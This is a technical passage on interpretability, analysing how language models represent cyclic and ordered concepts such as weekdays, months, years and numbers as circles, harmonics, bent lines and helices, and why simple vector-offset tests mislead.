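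$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=n+n(n-1)\,m,\qquad m=-\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

This mean cosine is −0.167 for the days and −0.091 for the months. No set of $n$ vectors can have a lower mean, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. But both values are close enough to zero that a reader might think the offsets are unrelated. The mean combines neighbouring steps with distant ones. A lag profile, which gives the average cosine for each number of steps between two offsets, would separate them.

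Unequal steps raise the mean cosine between offsets. Gupta and colleagues found neighbouring days 44 to 60 degrees apart in Llama-3.1-8B, so the longest step could be a third longer than the shortest. If all the days are equally far from the centre, the mean cosine in the plane of the circle would still lie between −0.167 and −0.143.

### Approximate agreement

No concept passes the test perfectly. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) explains why vector arithmetic can solve analogies even when the sum does not equal the target word's vector. So the relation "next day" might be a translation with large errors.

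One can check this by looking for the single vector $v$ that comes closest to all the offsets. Since they sum to zero, the total squared error is

$$\sum_i\lVert d_i-v\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2+n\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

which is smallest at $v=0$. The best translation for "next day" leaves every day where it is, and any other choice makes the fit worse. For male⇒female, the errors of individual pairs can largely cancel out and leave a common direction. On a cycle, the errors of any proposed vector $v$ average exactly $-v$, so what cancels is the common direction itself.

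Individual analogies can still succeed. Suppose the days form a regular circle. Adding the offset from Monday to Tuesday to the point for Tuesday gives a point closest to Wednesday, and adding it to Sunday gives a point closest to Monday. The offset fails for the other four days, Wednesday to Saturday, and for Friday and Saturday the result is closest to the previous day. A researcher who tried only the steps next to Monday–Tuesday could conclude that the offset generalises.

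### Leaving out Sunday to Monday

Without the pair (Sunday, Monday), the contradiction disappears, and the six remaining offsets could all be the same vector. But the relation is then "next day within a week that starts on Monday". The place to cut the cycle is a convention, and someone whose week starts on Sunday would leave out (Saturday, Sunday) instead.

The omission also does nothing to make a circle look straight. With equal steps, the remaining $n-1$ rescaled offsets sum to minus the missing one, which has length one. Hence

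$$1=(n-1)+(n-1)(n-2)\,m,\qquad m=-\frac{1}{n-1},$$

exactly as before.

The leave-one-out score does change. On a regular circle, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the offset under test and the missing one. The other offsets sum to minus the sum of these two, so the score is $-|\cos(\varphi/2)|$. The two steps next to the gap score −0.90, the next two −0.62, and the two farthest −0.22, for an average of −0.58.

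*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon and months at the corners of a dodecagon, so evenly spaced points on a circle are a reasonable model for both. When the step from December to January is left out, ten of the remaining eleven month steps have an average score of −0.66. The step from June to July has no defined score because the other ten steps sum to zero.

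Two other arrangements, a simplex and an evenly spaced straight line, show how little these numbers depend on the circle. In a simplex, all the items are equally far apart and have no order.

| Arrangement of the seven days | Mean pairwise cosine, all seven pairs | Leave-one-out score, all seven pairs | Mean pairwise cosine, without Sunday to Monday | Leave-one-out score, without Sunday to Monday |
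|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular circle | −0.17 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| Simplex | −0.17 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.64 |
| Straight line | 0.43 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A leave-one-out score of −1 on a cycle shows only that the list of pairs closes, which the researcher already knew, so it is not evidence of a circle. Running the test again without the last pair is worthwhile because it identifies a straight line, whose score rises from −1 to 1. But it hardly separates a circle from a set with no order, because their scores of −0.58 and −0.64 are too close to tell apart in noisy data.

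### Sequences with two ends

A similar cancellation affects sequences that never return to their start, such as the numbers from 1 to 9. In the sum of the consecutive offsets, every item except the first and last appears once with each sign. For $n$ items the mean offset is therefore

$$\bar d=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)=\frac{x_n-x_1}{n-1}.$$

The estimated direction for "next number", averaged over eight offsets, is the direction from 1 to 9. A researcher could replace the vectors for 2 to 8 with any others and get the same estimate, so the average provides no more evidence about the direction than the vectors for 1 and 9 alone.

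The length of the mean offset is more informative. Dividing it by the average length of a step gives

$$\frac{\lVert\bar d\rVert}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert}=\frac{\lVert x_n-x_1\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert},$$

the straight-line distance between the ends divided by the length of the path. The ratio is 1 for a straight line traversed in one direction and 0 for a closed loop. Biologists call it the straightness index, and *Amino acids integrate behaviors in nerveless placozoans* uses it to describe how the tiny animal *Trichoplax* crawls about.

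If the steps are equally long, this ratio also fixes the mean pairwise cosine. Fournier and colleagues proved that the average cosine between offsets and their mean direction equals the length of the mean of the rescaled offsets. With equal steps, that length is the straightness ratio $R$. Solving their formula for the mean pairwise cosine of $N$ offsets gives

$$m=\frac{N R^2-1}{N-1}.$$

The score can depend heavily on where the sequence stops. On a regular circle of days, the path from Monday to Thursday has three steps and a ratio of 0.75, which makes the mean pairwise cosine 0.34. Continuing to Sunday lowers the ratio to 0.17 and the cosine to −0.17. The same circle can therefore appear to have a moderately consistent direction or none.

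### Representing the cycle without a shared offset

Adding one constant vector to a model's activations can still make the model name the next day. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* builds such a vector from prompts that contain examples of a task, such as naming the next item in various sequences. It averages the outputs of a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) over these prompts, sums the averages, and adds the result to the activations on a new prompt with no examples. Given Sunday, December and z, GPT-J repeated the input when no vector was added. Adding the "next item" vector at layer 9 made it answer Monday, January and a, and a "previous item" vector made it answer Saturday, November and y.

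This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the vector isn't the offset between two days. It behaves more like an instruction to find the next item, which the later layers still have to work out. Its effect drops sharply when it is added about two-thirds of the way through the network or later. Successful steering with one vector is therefore no evidence that the days' offsets are parallel.

Dai's theorem rules out a fixed offset, but not every kind of linearity. Yao and colleagues point out that a circle of days is compatible with a linear feature that occupies two dimensions instead of one. A linear probe can also separate any one day from the other six, since each lies at a corner of the shape they form. Lee and colleagues use "feature" for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate, so the term covers both "next day" and "Monday". "Next day" can lack a shared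 offset even though "Monday" has its own direction.

Representing the relation itself requires giving up addition or changing the space. *TorusE* (Ebisu and Ichise, 2017) keeps translations but moves them to a torus, where each coordinate wraps around like the hours on a clock. Seven steps of a seventh of a turn then return to the starting point.

Dai suggests replacing addition with multiplication. Invertible matrices can represent any family of relations with the structure of a group, including those where order matters, as it does for "son's wife" and "wife's son". Researchers can fit such a matrix to a model's vectors. A cycle of $k$ items doesn't need a general matrix. If the items are complex numbers, multiplying by $e^{2\pi i/k}$ turns each into the next, and $k$ multiplications return it to its start because $e^{2\pi i}=1$. For antonyms the factor is −1, which puts "big" and "small"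 on opposite sides of the origin, and for the days of the week it is a rotation of 51.4 degrees. Sun and colleagues' knowledge-graph method multiplies each coordinate by a complex number of length one. *Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) shows that this method can model every finite group of relations in which order doesn't matter.

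## Rotation: weekdays and months on a circle

A relation is a rotation if the same turn about a common centre carries every item to the next one. Write $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the vectors of the items in order, with $x_{n+1}=x_1$, and $c$ for the centre. If $R$ is the matrix that turns their plane through $2\pi/n$, then

$$x_{k+1}-c=R\,(x_k-c)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

The angle is 51.4 degrees for the days and 30 degrees for the months.

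### Offsets that turn with the items

Subtracting this equation for one item from the equation for the next removes the centre and leaves a rule for the offsets:

$$d_{k+1}=x_{k+2}-x_{k+1}=R\,(x_{k+1}-x_k)=R\,d_k.$$

Each offset is the previous one turned through the same angle. All of them have length $2r\sin(\pi/n)$, where $r$ is the radius of the circle, and two offsets that lie $\ell$ steps apart have cosine $\cos(2\pi\ell/n)$. This gives the lag profile of a regular circle:

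| Steps between the two offsets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | | | |
| Months | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

The rows stop at half a cycle because four days forward is the same as three days back. If the days or months lay on a straight line, every entry would be 1. Averaging over all pairs gives the −0.17 and −0.09 derived earlier, but loses a very regular pattern.

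Days are less evenly spaced in real models. When points are unevenly spaced on a circle, the angle between consecutive offsets is the average of the two gaps they span. Gupta and colleagues found gaps of 44.5 to 59.6 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, so cosines between consecutive offsets in the plane of the circle should lie between 0.51 and 0.71, still easy to distinguish from the cosine of 1 that a straight line would give.

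### How researchers found the circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found the weekday and month circles through a general search, without collecting days and months in advance. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then almost every point on the circle needs both, and training penalises using more vectors than necessary. A large dictionary will therefore probably contain many vectors for one circle, with similar directions for neighbouring points.

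The researchers grouped the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They plotted each set of rebuilt activations on its principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they capture. On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both circles almost exactly.

About 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2-small were sorted into 1,000 groups, and about 500 of the groups were inspected by eye. Three stood out: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, 65,536 dictionary vectors gave about 2,700 groups. Among the roughly 2,000 inspected, only the days and months were clear cases. Mistral's circles also included related words in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December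 and January. Inspecting plots by eye favours shapes that people already recognise, but two statistical indices also ranked the three GPT-2 groups among the top 30 of the 1,000.

The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly an activation expressed the feature, which also set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone than a flat ring. If one prompt expresses "Monday" weakly and another expresses "Tuesday" strongly, their offset runs along the cone as well as around it. Averaging each day's activations over the same set of prompts reduces this problem.

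The circle can also be found without an autoencoder. In questions such as "Two days from Monday is", the activations at the day or month token formed a circle along their two leading components in many, but not all, layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Gupta and colleagues checked the order without a plot, by finding the shortest closed tour through the seven day centroids. It followed calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. There are 360 possible tours, so this would rarely happen by chance at one layer, but the layers are too closely related to count as 27 separate confirmations.

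The choice of token matters more than the choice of layer. Gupta and colleagues found that, in web text, the circle shrank to about a tenth of its radius at the words after the weekday. An offset test should therefore use the activation at the item's own token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also finds the circles at the input token, although it reports that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic in base 10.

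The rotation in the definition maps the seven weekday points onto one another and doesn't require anything to lie between them. In the earlier work, "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday in Mistral, which suggested a continuous ring of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama with clock times, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the days about as far.

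### A loop that leaves the plane

A circle in a two-dimensional plot may be a projection of a more complicated loop. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took the same kind of day and month activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, scaled each to length one and plotted three components instead of two. The loops looked like the familiar rings from above, but from other angles they rose and fell along the third component.

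They suggest that such bending helps a model because its layers rely heavily on weighted sums of an activation's entries. If the months lie on a flat circle, a weighted sum can produce only a wave that rises and falls once a year. If the circle bends into more dimensions, a weighted sum could also peak twice a year or single out one month more sharply.

Modell and colleagues also examined 365 dates, from "1st January" to "31st December", in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. The dates formed a closed loop. The researchers projected the embeddings onto a few leading components and estimated distances along the loop by adding up steps between near neighbours. These distances had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between the dates. Cosine similarity tracked the number of days between two dates only when the dates were close together.

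Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found a similar contrast in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, because the model gives some probability to the neighbours of the right answer. Distances along one loop correlated with distances along the other at 0.99 for days and 0.89 for months. Using straight-line distances between the activations lowered the correlations to 0.89 and 0.53.

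On a flat circle, the straight-line distance between two points depends only on the length of the arc between them, even if the points are unevenly spaced, so the two methods should give similar correlations. The large gap between their correlations for months is strong evidence that the months' loop is not a flat circle, at least for answers in a late layer.

### Why co-occurrence produces circles

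Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace both the circle and its bends to how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together within a short stretch of text, and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Algorithms such as word2vec approximately factorise the matrix

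$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

whose entries are positive for words that occur together more often than chance. In the simplest version of the theory, with enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in $M$.

The main assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. March and May should have the same value as August and October. In Wikipedia this holds well. Each row of the months' matrix is then the previous row shifted by one place, and sines and cosines diagonalise any such matrix. To see why, write $C(a)$ for the entry at an interval of $a$ months and apply the matrix to a wave that completes $m$ turns in one cycle:

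$$\sum_j C(j-k)\,e^{2\pi i mj/n}=\Big(\sum_a C(a)\,e^{2\pi i ma/n}\Big)e^{2\pi i mk/n}=\lambda_m\,e^{2\pi i mk/n}.$$

The output is the same wave multiplied by a number $\lambda_m$. $\lambda_m$ is real because $C$ is the same forwards and backwards, and it is the same for the sine and cosine with the same $m$.

Proposition 1 of the paper turns these waves into coordinates. After centring the vectors and rotating them to their principal components, item $k$ lies at

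$$\bar w_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\,\Big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\theta_k,\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\theta_k,\ \dots\Big],\qquad \theta_k=\frac{2\pi k}{n}.$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year, the next two trace another circle twice a year, and so on. Each pair is a harmonic, and the full arrangement combines all of them. Seven days have three harmonics and twelve months have six, the last of which has a single coordinate that alternates between two values.

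The sizes of the harmonics depend on how co-occurrence falls with distance. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay, summed over repeated trips round the year, fits the months well. For this case, Corollary 2 gives the amplitude of harmonic $m$ as

$$a_m=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2m^2}}$$

when there are many items. Here $\sigma$ is the distance over which co-occurrence decays, in units of half a cycle. Amplitudes shrink as $m$ grows, so a plot of the top two components shows the first harmonic, a clean circle. A third component adds part of the second harmonic and bends the circle into a saddle, much like a Pringles crisp. That fits the weaving that Modell and colleagues saw. (The same approach gives bent open curves for sequences with two ends, such as years.)

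The proof covers word embeddings, and the evidence for language models is that the predicted and observed shapes match closely. Karkada and colleagues compared month embeddings built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia with month activations in Gemma 2 2B. "May" distorted the circle because it is also a verb. On its own, it stayed off the circle in every layer of Gemma, but after "The month of the year is" the distortion faded from layer to layer. One displaced month distorts two offsets, so an offset test should use prompts that make the word's meaning clear.

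The detailed measurements concern months and dates. The theory applies to weekdays only as far as the same symmetry holds. Exact symmetry would make all the gaps equal, so the uneven gaps in Llama suggest that the symmetry is approximate.

### Erasing the months' own co-occurrences

The circle might merely reflect how often writers mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by erasing that information. Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but in the experiment they instead set every month–month entry in the matrix to zero, the value for words that occur together only by chance. This is milder than deleting sentences, which would also change how often the months occur with other words.

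With a vocabulary of 25,000 and 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left "May" out when they computed the components.) The dot products between months also came close to the erased co-occurrence values.

The information remains in how often the months occur with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more often with August. Many words depend on the time of year in this way, and fitting them all at once in a limited number of dimensions places the months by season. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The order survives the erasure because the eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block has only 144 entries.

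So the circle doesn't depend on texts that list the months in order. But the argument holds only if the embedding has a limited number of dimensions. In the simplest theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros and lose the circle.

### Subtraction amplifies the higher harmonics

The stack of harmonics has an awkward consequence for offset tests. In harmonic $m$, the items lie on a circle of some radius $r_m$, and each step turns them through $2\pi m/n$. The offset in that harmonic is a chord of length $2r_m\sin(\pi m/n)$, so its squared length is

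$$4\sin^2\!\Big(\frac{\pi m}{n}\Big)\,r_m^2.$$

The items' positions in this harmonic have variance $r_m^2$, so subtracting neighbours multiplies that variance by $4\sin^2(\pi m/n)$. This factor is small for the first harmonic, where positions change little from one day to the next, and close to 4 for the highest, where each step goes almost to the opposite side of the circle.

Suppose the three harmonics of the week account for 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the variance in position. The exact version of Corollary 2 for seven items gives similar shares of 58, 25 and 17 per cent if co-occurrence halves with each extra day of separation.

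| | Harmonic 1 | Harmonic 2 | Harmonic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn per day | 51.4° | 102.9° | 154.3° |
| Share of position variance | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Weight $4\sin^2(\pi m/7)$ | 0.75 | 2.45 | 3.80 |
| Share of squared offset length | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Cosine between consecutive offsets | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

All the offsets have the same length, so the overall cosine is the average of the last row weighted by the row above it:

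$$0.277\times0.623-0.374\times0.223-0.349\times0.901\approx-0.23.$$

The cosines between offsets at lags of one, two and three are −0.23, −0.18 and −0.09, compared with 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90 for a flat circle. A plot of the two leading components would still show a perfect heptagon. If the other two harmonics keep their ratio of five to three, the first must account for more than about 78 per cent of the variance for consecutive offsets to have a positive cosine.

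The dot products show where the sign comes from. Let $G(\ell)$ be the dot product of two items $\ell$ steps apart. Two offsets that lie $\ell$ steps apart then have the dot product

$$d_k\cdot d_{k+\ell}=2G(\ell)-G(\ell-1)-G(\ell+1).$$

For consecutive offsets this is positive only if similarity drops less from zero steps to one than from one step to two. A flat circle behaves that way, because similarity falls slowly at first and faster later. An exponential does the opposite. If similarity shrinks by a factor $q$ with each step, then summing over repeated trips round the cycle makes $G(\ell)$ proportional to $q^\ell+q^{n-\ell}$, and the cosine is

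$$-\frac{(1-q)\,\big(q^{\ell-1}+q^{\,n-\ell-1}\big)}{2\,\big(1-q^{\,n-1}\big)}.$$

The cosine between two different offsets is negative at every lag, for any $q$. For consecutive offsets it lies between −1/2 and −1/(n−1). If the exponential held exactly, an offset test in the full space could never produce the profile of a circle, even though the points would form a perfect circle in the leading plane.

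It is uncertain how closely real models follow this, because the result depends on the part of the curve that fits worst. Karkada and colleagues report excellent agreement with the exponential except on the main diagonal, which gives each month's similarity to itself. They argue that the error doesn't matter for their purpose because it changes every eigenvalue by the same amount and so doesn't change their order. But it does change the share of each harmonic, and the diagonal value $G(0)$ appears directly in the formula for the cosine between consecutive offsets. A larger $G(0)$ makes that cosine more negative, and a small enough one could make it positive.

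### Recovering the rotation

One remedy is to project the items onto the plane of the first harmonic before subtracting. In the example above, the profile is then exactly 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. The plane should be computed from the centroids, because individual activations may vary more with something other than the day. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", the first component mostly captured the clock time, and the weekday circle lay in the second and third.

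Computing the leading plane from the offsets themselves would be a mistake. In the example, this would select the second harmonic, which has the largest share of the offsets. The days in that plane also lie on a regular circle, but in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and the lag profile is −0.22, −0.90 and 0.62.

Projection discards the variance outside the plane, 40 per cent of the total in this example, so a researcher should report that share next to the profile. Projection can also make unordered points look more circular than they are, and the profile in the plane can't rule this out by itself.

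Longer steps avoid the projection. On a flat circle, "three days later" is also a rotation, and moving its starting day forward by one turns the offset through the same 51.4 degrees. The lag profile is therefore the same for steps of any length, apart from a whole number of cycles. With higher harmonics it isn't, because a step of $s$ items gives harmonic $m$ the weight $4\sin^2(\pi ms/n)$. For the week in the example, this changes the profile in the full space considerably:

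| Offset | Share of harmonic 1 | Starts 1 day apart | Starts 2 days apart | Starts 3 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day later | 28% | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Two days later | 58% | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Three days later | 80% | 0.37 | −0.16 | −0.71 |
| Any of these on a flat circle | 100% | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

Three-day offsets also avoid the distortions of linked pairs, because neighboring pairs such as Monday to Thursday and Tuesday to Friday share no day. If the days had no order, the cosine between these offsets would be 0.

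For months, the half-year step works well because it cancels every even harmonic. Suppose similarity shrinks to 0.7 of its value with each month of separation. The first harmonic then accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, and consecutive one-month offsets have a cosine of −0.16. Half-year offsets that start one, two and three months apart have cosines of 0.60, 0.28 and 0, much closer to the 0.87, 0.50 and 0 of a flat circle. Only six half-year offsets can be compared, since July to January is January to July reversed.

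## Ordered sequences that do not return: straight lines, bent lines and helices

Years and whole numbers never return to their start, so "next year" and "one more" could each have a shared direction. Whether they do depends on the shape of the sequence. On a straight line with equal steps, all the offsets are the same vector. If the steps shrink along the line, the offsets stay parallel but differ in length. On a bent or rippled line, their direction drifts, and on a helix it turns while the sequence keeps advancing. The usual scores are perfect for both kinds of straight line but can take almost any value for the other shapes.

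### Compressed number lines

On a logarithmic number line, which psychologists use to describe how people judge quantities, the step from $n$ to $n+1$ has length $\log\frac{n+1}{n}$, so larger numbers are closer together. Every cosine between the offsets is 1, but from 1 to 9 the first step is 5.9 times as long as the last. Adding the mean offset to 1 gives a point closer to 1 than to 2, and adding it to 8 gives a point beyond 10. "One more" is therefore not a translation on this line, although "twice as many" is, because $\log 2n-\log n$ is the same for every $n$.

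In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of spacing in six language models. They sampled numbers near successive powers of ten, recorded the activations just before the model repeated each number, and projected them onto their first principal component. They then estimated the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. Even spacing gives a factor of 10 and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. Mistral-7B had a factor of 1.05, while Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-2-7B had 0.54, 0.58 and 0.83, which means their spacing was compressed even more than logarithmic spacing. In Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were not reliably in order (a rank correlation of 0.41).

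A supervised projection onto the direction that best predicts the number gave a larger factor in all six models, up to about 15 in Mistral. So a probe can make a compressed line look evenly spaced. Part of the compression may come from the length of the text rather than quantity. In Pythia, random letter strings of matching length had a factor of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, almost the same as numbers, but in GPT-2 Large the strings had hardly any order.

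This method can't show that the line is straight, because projecting onto one component puts all offsets along one line whatever their original shape. Here the component accounted for only 31 to 60 per cent of the variance.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) instead uses distances in the full space. The study compared 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and durations and lengths in Llama and Mistral. In the main analysis, differences in logarithm predicted the distances better than plain differences at every layer. In Llama's best layers for numbers, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one.

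Distances can reveal whether a line is straight, because they determine the angle between two consecutive offsets. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$,

$$\cos(d_1,d_2)=\frac{D_{13}^2-D_{12}^2-D_{23}^2}{2\,D_{12}D_{23}}.$$

But Cacioli's formula for the distances adds a constant to the logarithmic term, and rank correlations ignore constants. Suppose the constant is as large as the contribution of one doubling. Then 1 and 2 are two units apart, as are 2 and 4, while 1 and 4 are three units apart. The cosine between the offset from 1 to 2 and the offset from 2 to 4 is $(9-4-4)/8=0.125$, so they are nearly at right angles. Cacioli accepts that the distances don't determine the format and claims only that the distances are compressed.

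A separate test of the steps doesn't establish whether they shrink as numbers grow. Cacioli defines precision as one divided by the distance between neighbouring values, and predicts that it falls as numbers grow. This held for Llama's numbers but not for Mistral's or Qwen's. By this definition, however, falling precision means growing steps, which is the opposite of compression. The distances also depend on the choice of values, which are unevenly spaced (the list goes from 9 to 10 and then to 15). Plotting the lengths of equal numerical steps, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, would be a cleaner test.

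### Why open sequences ripple

The co-occurrence theory that explains the harmonics of the months also covers sequences with two ends. In Proposition 3, Karkada and colleagues place the items evenly from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ and assume that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. A simple differential operator undoes this function:

$$\big(1-\sigma^2\partial_x^2\big)\,e^{-|x|/\sigma}=2\sigma\,\delta(x),$$

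where $\delta$ is a spike at zero. Each principal component must therefore be a function whose second derivative is a negative multiple of itself, apart from a constant. Such functions are waves. Up to normalisation, the components and their amplitudes are

$$\sin(k_nx)\ \ (n\text{ odd}),\qquad \cos(k_nx)-\tfrac{\sin k_n}{k_n}\ \ (n\text{ even}),\qquad a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}.$$

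On a closed cycle, every wave has to complete a whole number of turns. Here the conditions at the two ends set the frequencies instead: $\tan k=-\sigma k$ for the sines and $\tan k=k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for the cosines. If similarity decays over half the length of the sequence ($\sigma=1$), the first four components are:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns from one end to the other | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.56 | 2.02 |
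| Share of variance | 45% | 20% | 9% | 6% |

The first component captures most of the order, and the later ones add the ripples. Even the first is not quite monotonic, because its frequency $k_1$ always exceeds $\pi/2$ and the sine therefore peaks before the sequence ends. In this example, the outer 11 per cent at each end folds back. The line forms a horseshoe in the plane of the first two components, and its direction turns through about 400 degrees from one end to the other. Offsets can therefore rotate through more than a full turn in a two-dimensional plot even when the sequence never closes.

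Karkada and colleagues compared these curves with the representations of the years 1700 to 2020 in Wikipedia word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, and found close agreement. The embeddings have kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that the similarity of two years no longer depends only on the interval between them. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations, which adds a repeating component to the smooth curve.

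What an offset test would find follows from the exponential. If similarity shrinks by a factor $q$ with each step, the earlier formula for the dot product of two offsets applies with $G(\ell)=q^\ell$, and offsets that lie $j$ steps apart have cosine

$$-\tfrac12\,q^{\,j-1}(1-q).$$

For 321 years and $\sigma=1$, consecutive offsets have a cosine of −0.003, and each yearly offset is almost exactly perpendicular to every other. The years are still perfectly ordered, because the squared distance between two years is proportional to $1-q^\ell$, which grows with the interval $\ell$ between them. A researcher who looked only at offsets would conclude that the model has no representation of "next year".

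Longer steps don't help, because under the exponential the offsets of any two non-overlapping intervals of the same length have a negative cosine. Keeping only the leading components helps because it removes the fastest ripples, so neighbouring offsets can point in similar directions. Real models represent years in a limited number of dimensions alongside everything else, which may already remove some of these ripples.

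Offset scores tend to miss a smooth bend. Suppose a long sequence bends evenly into a half-circle, so its last step points opposite to its first. The distance between its ends is $2/\pi$ times the length of the path. By the relation between straightness and cosines derived earlier, the mean pairwise cosine is about 0.41, and the average cosine with the mean direction is about 0.64. Both would usually pass for moderate consistency, although the steps at the two ends are perpendicular to the mean direction.

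### The number helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found both a line and circles in the activations for numbers. The paper studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which encode each number from 0 to 99 as a single token. After GPT-J's first layer, the leading principal component of the activations varied roughly linearly with the number. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. These periods correspond to whether a number is even and to its last digit.

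They combined the linear and periodic patterns in one formula. The activation for the number $a$ is a weighted sum of nine functions: $a$ itself, and $\cos(2\pi a/T)$ and $\sin(2\pi a/T)$ for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one period, the activation would trace an ordinary helix as $a$ increases. With four, it moves along a line while rotating around four circles at once. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

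The period of 100 needs some caution because it completes only one turn over the numbers 0 to 99, and within one turn a sine has a correlation of −0.78 with a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the directions for this sine and for the linear term overlapped, so this part of the helix could equally be a bend in the line. The period of 2 also needs some caution because its peak appeared when they analysed 360 numbers and disappeared with 361, although later experiments supported this period.

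The researchers tested the fit by running a model on one problem, replacing the activation for a number with the formula's version of another number, and measuring how far the output moved towards the new answer. For addition in GPT-J, the helix moved it by 7.21 units of log-odds, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for its first nine principal components. A ninth-degree polynomial, which can describe a smoothly bent line but not repeating circles, moved it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no useful effect.

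The helix did worse than the nine components on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down (4.55 against 5.24), multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), and solving $x-a=0$ (4.56 against 4.77). The polynomial did as well as the helix on the division task, which makes sense because the answer depends mainly on rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations probably have further structure. The helix also has a limited range, since GPT-J's leading component jumps at 100.

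Later work found similar periods elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, linear probes could read periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 from Llama's activations for sums, while longer periods gave a strong but more diffuse signal. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in language models with other architectures and in classical word embeddings. But a linear probe could separate the remainders in only some of these systems. A Fourier peak shows that some part of the vector repeats with a given period, but that part may be small compared with the variation between numbers that share a remainder.

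### How offsets turn on a helix

Take a helix with one circle. Each step advances a distance $c$ along the axis and turns through an angle $\theta$ around a circle of radius $r$. The offset has a fixed part of length $c$ and a turning part, a chord of length $a=2r\sin(\theta/2)$. The two parts are perpendicular, and only the second changes direction, so two offsets that lie $j$ steps apart have cosine

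$$\frac{c^2+a^2\cos j\theta}{c^2+a^2}.$$

With $c=0$ this is the lag profile of a circle, and with $a=0$ it equals 1 at every lag, as for a straight line. The cosine terms cancel over whole turns, so the average is $c^2/(c^2+a^2)$.

For a period of 10 with unit advance and unit radius, $a^2=0.38$ and the average is 0.72. The leave-one-out score of a long sequence would be about 0.85. A standard test would correctly report a strong shared direction but miss the turning. Noise around a straight line can produce the same average, but the profile would then be flat at 0.72 except for a dip to 0.59 between consecutive offsets. The helix's profile starts at 0.95, falls to 0.45 at half a turn and returns to 1 after a full turn.

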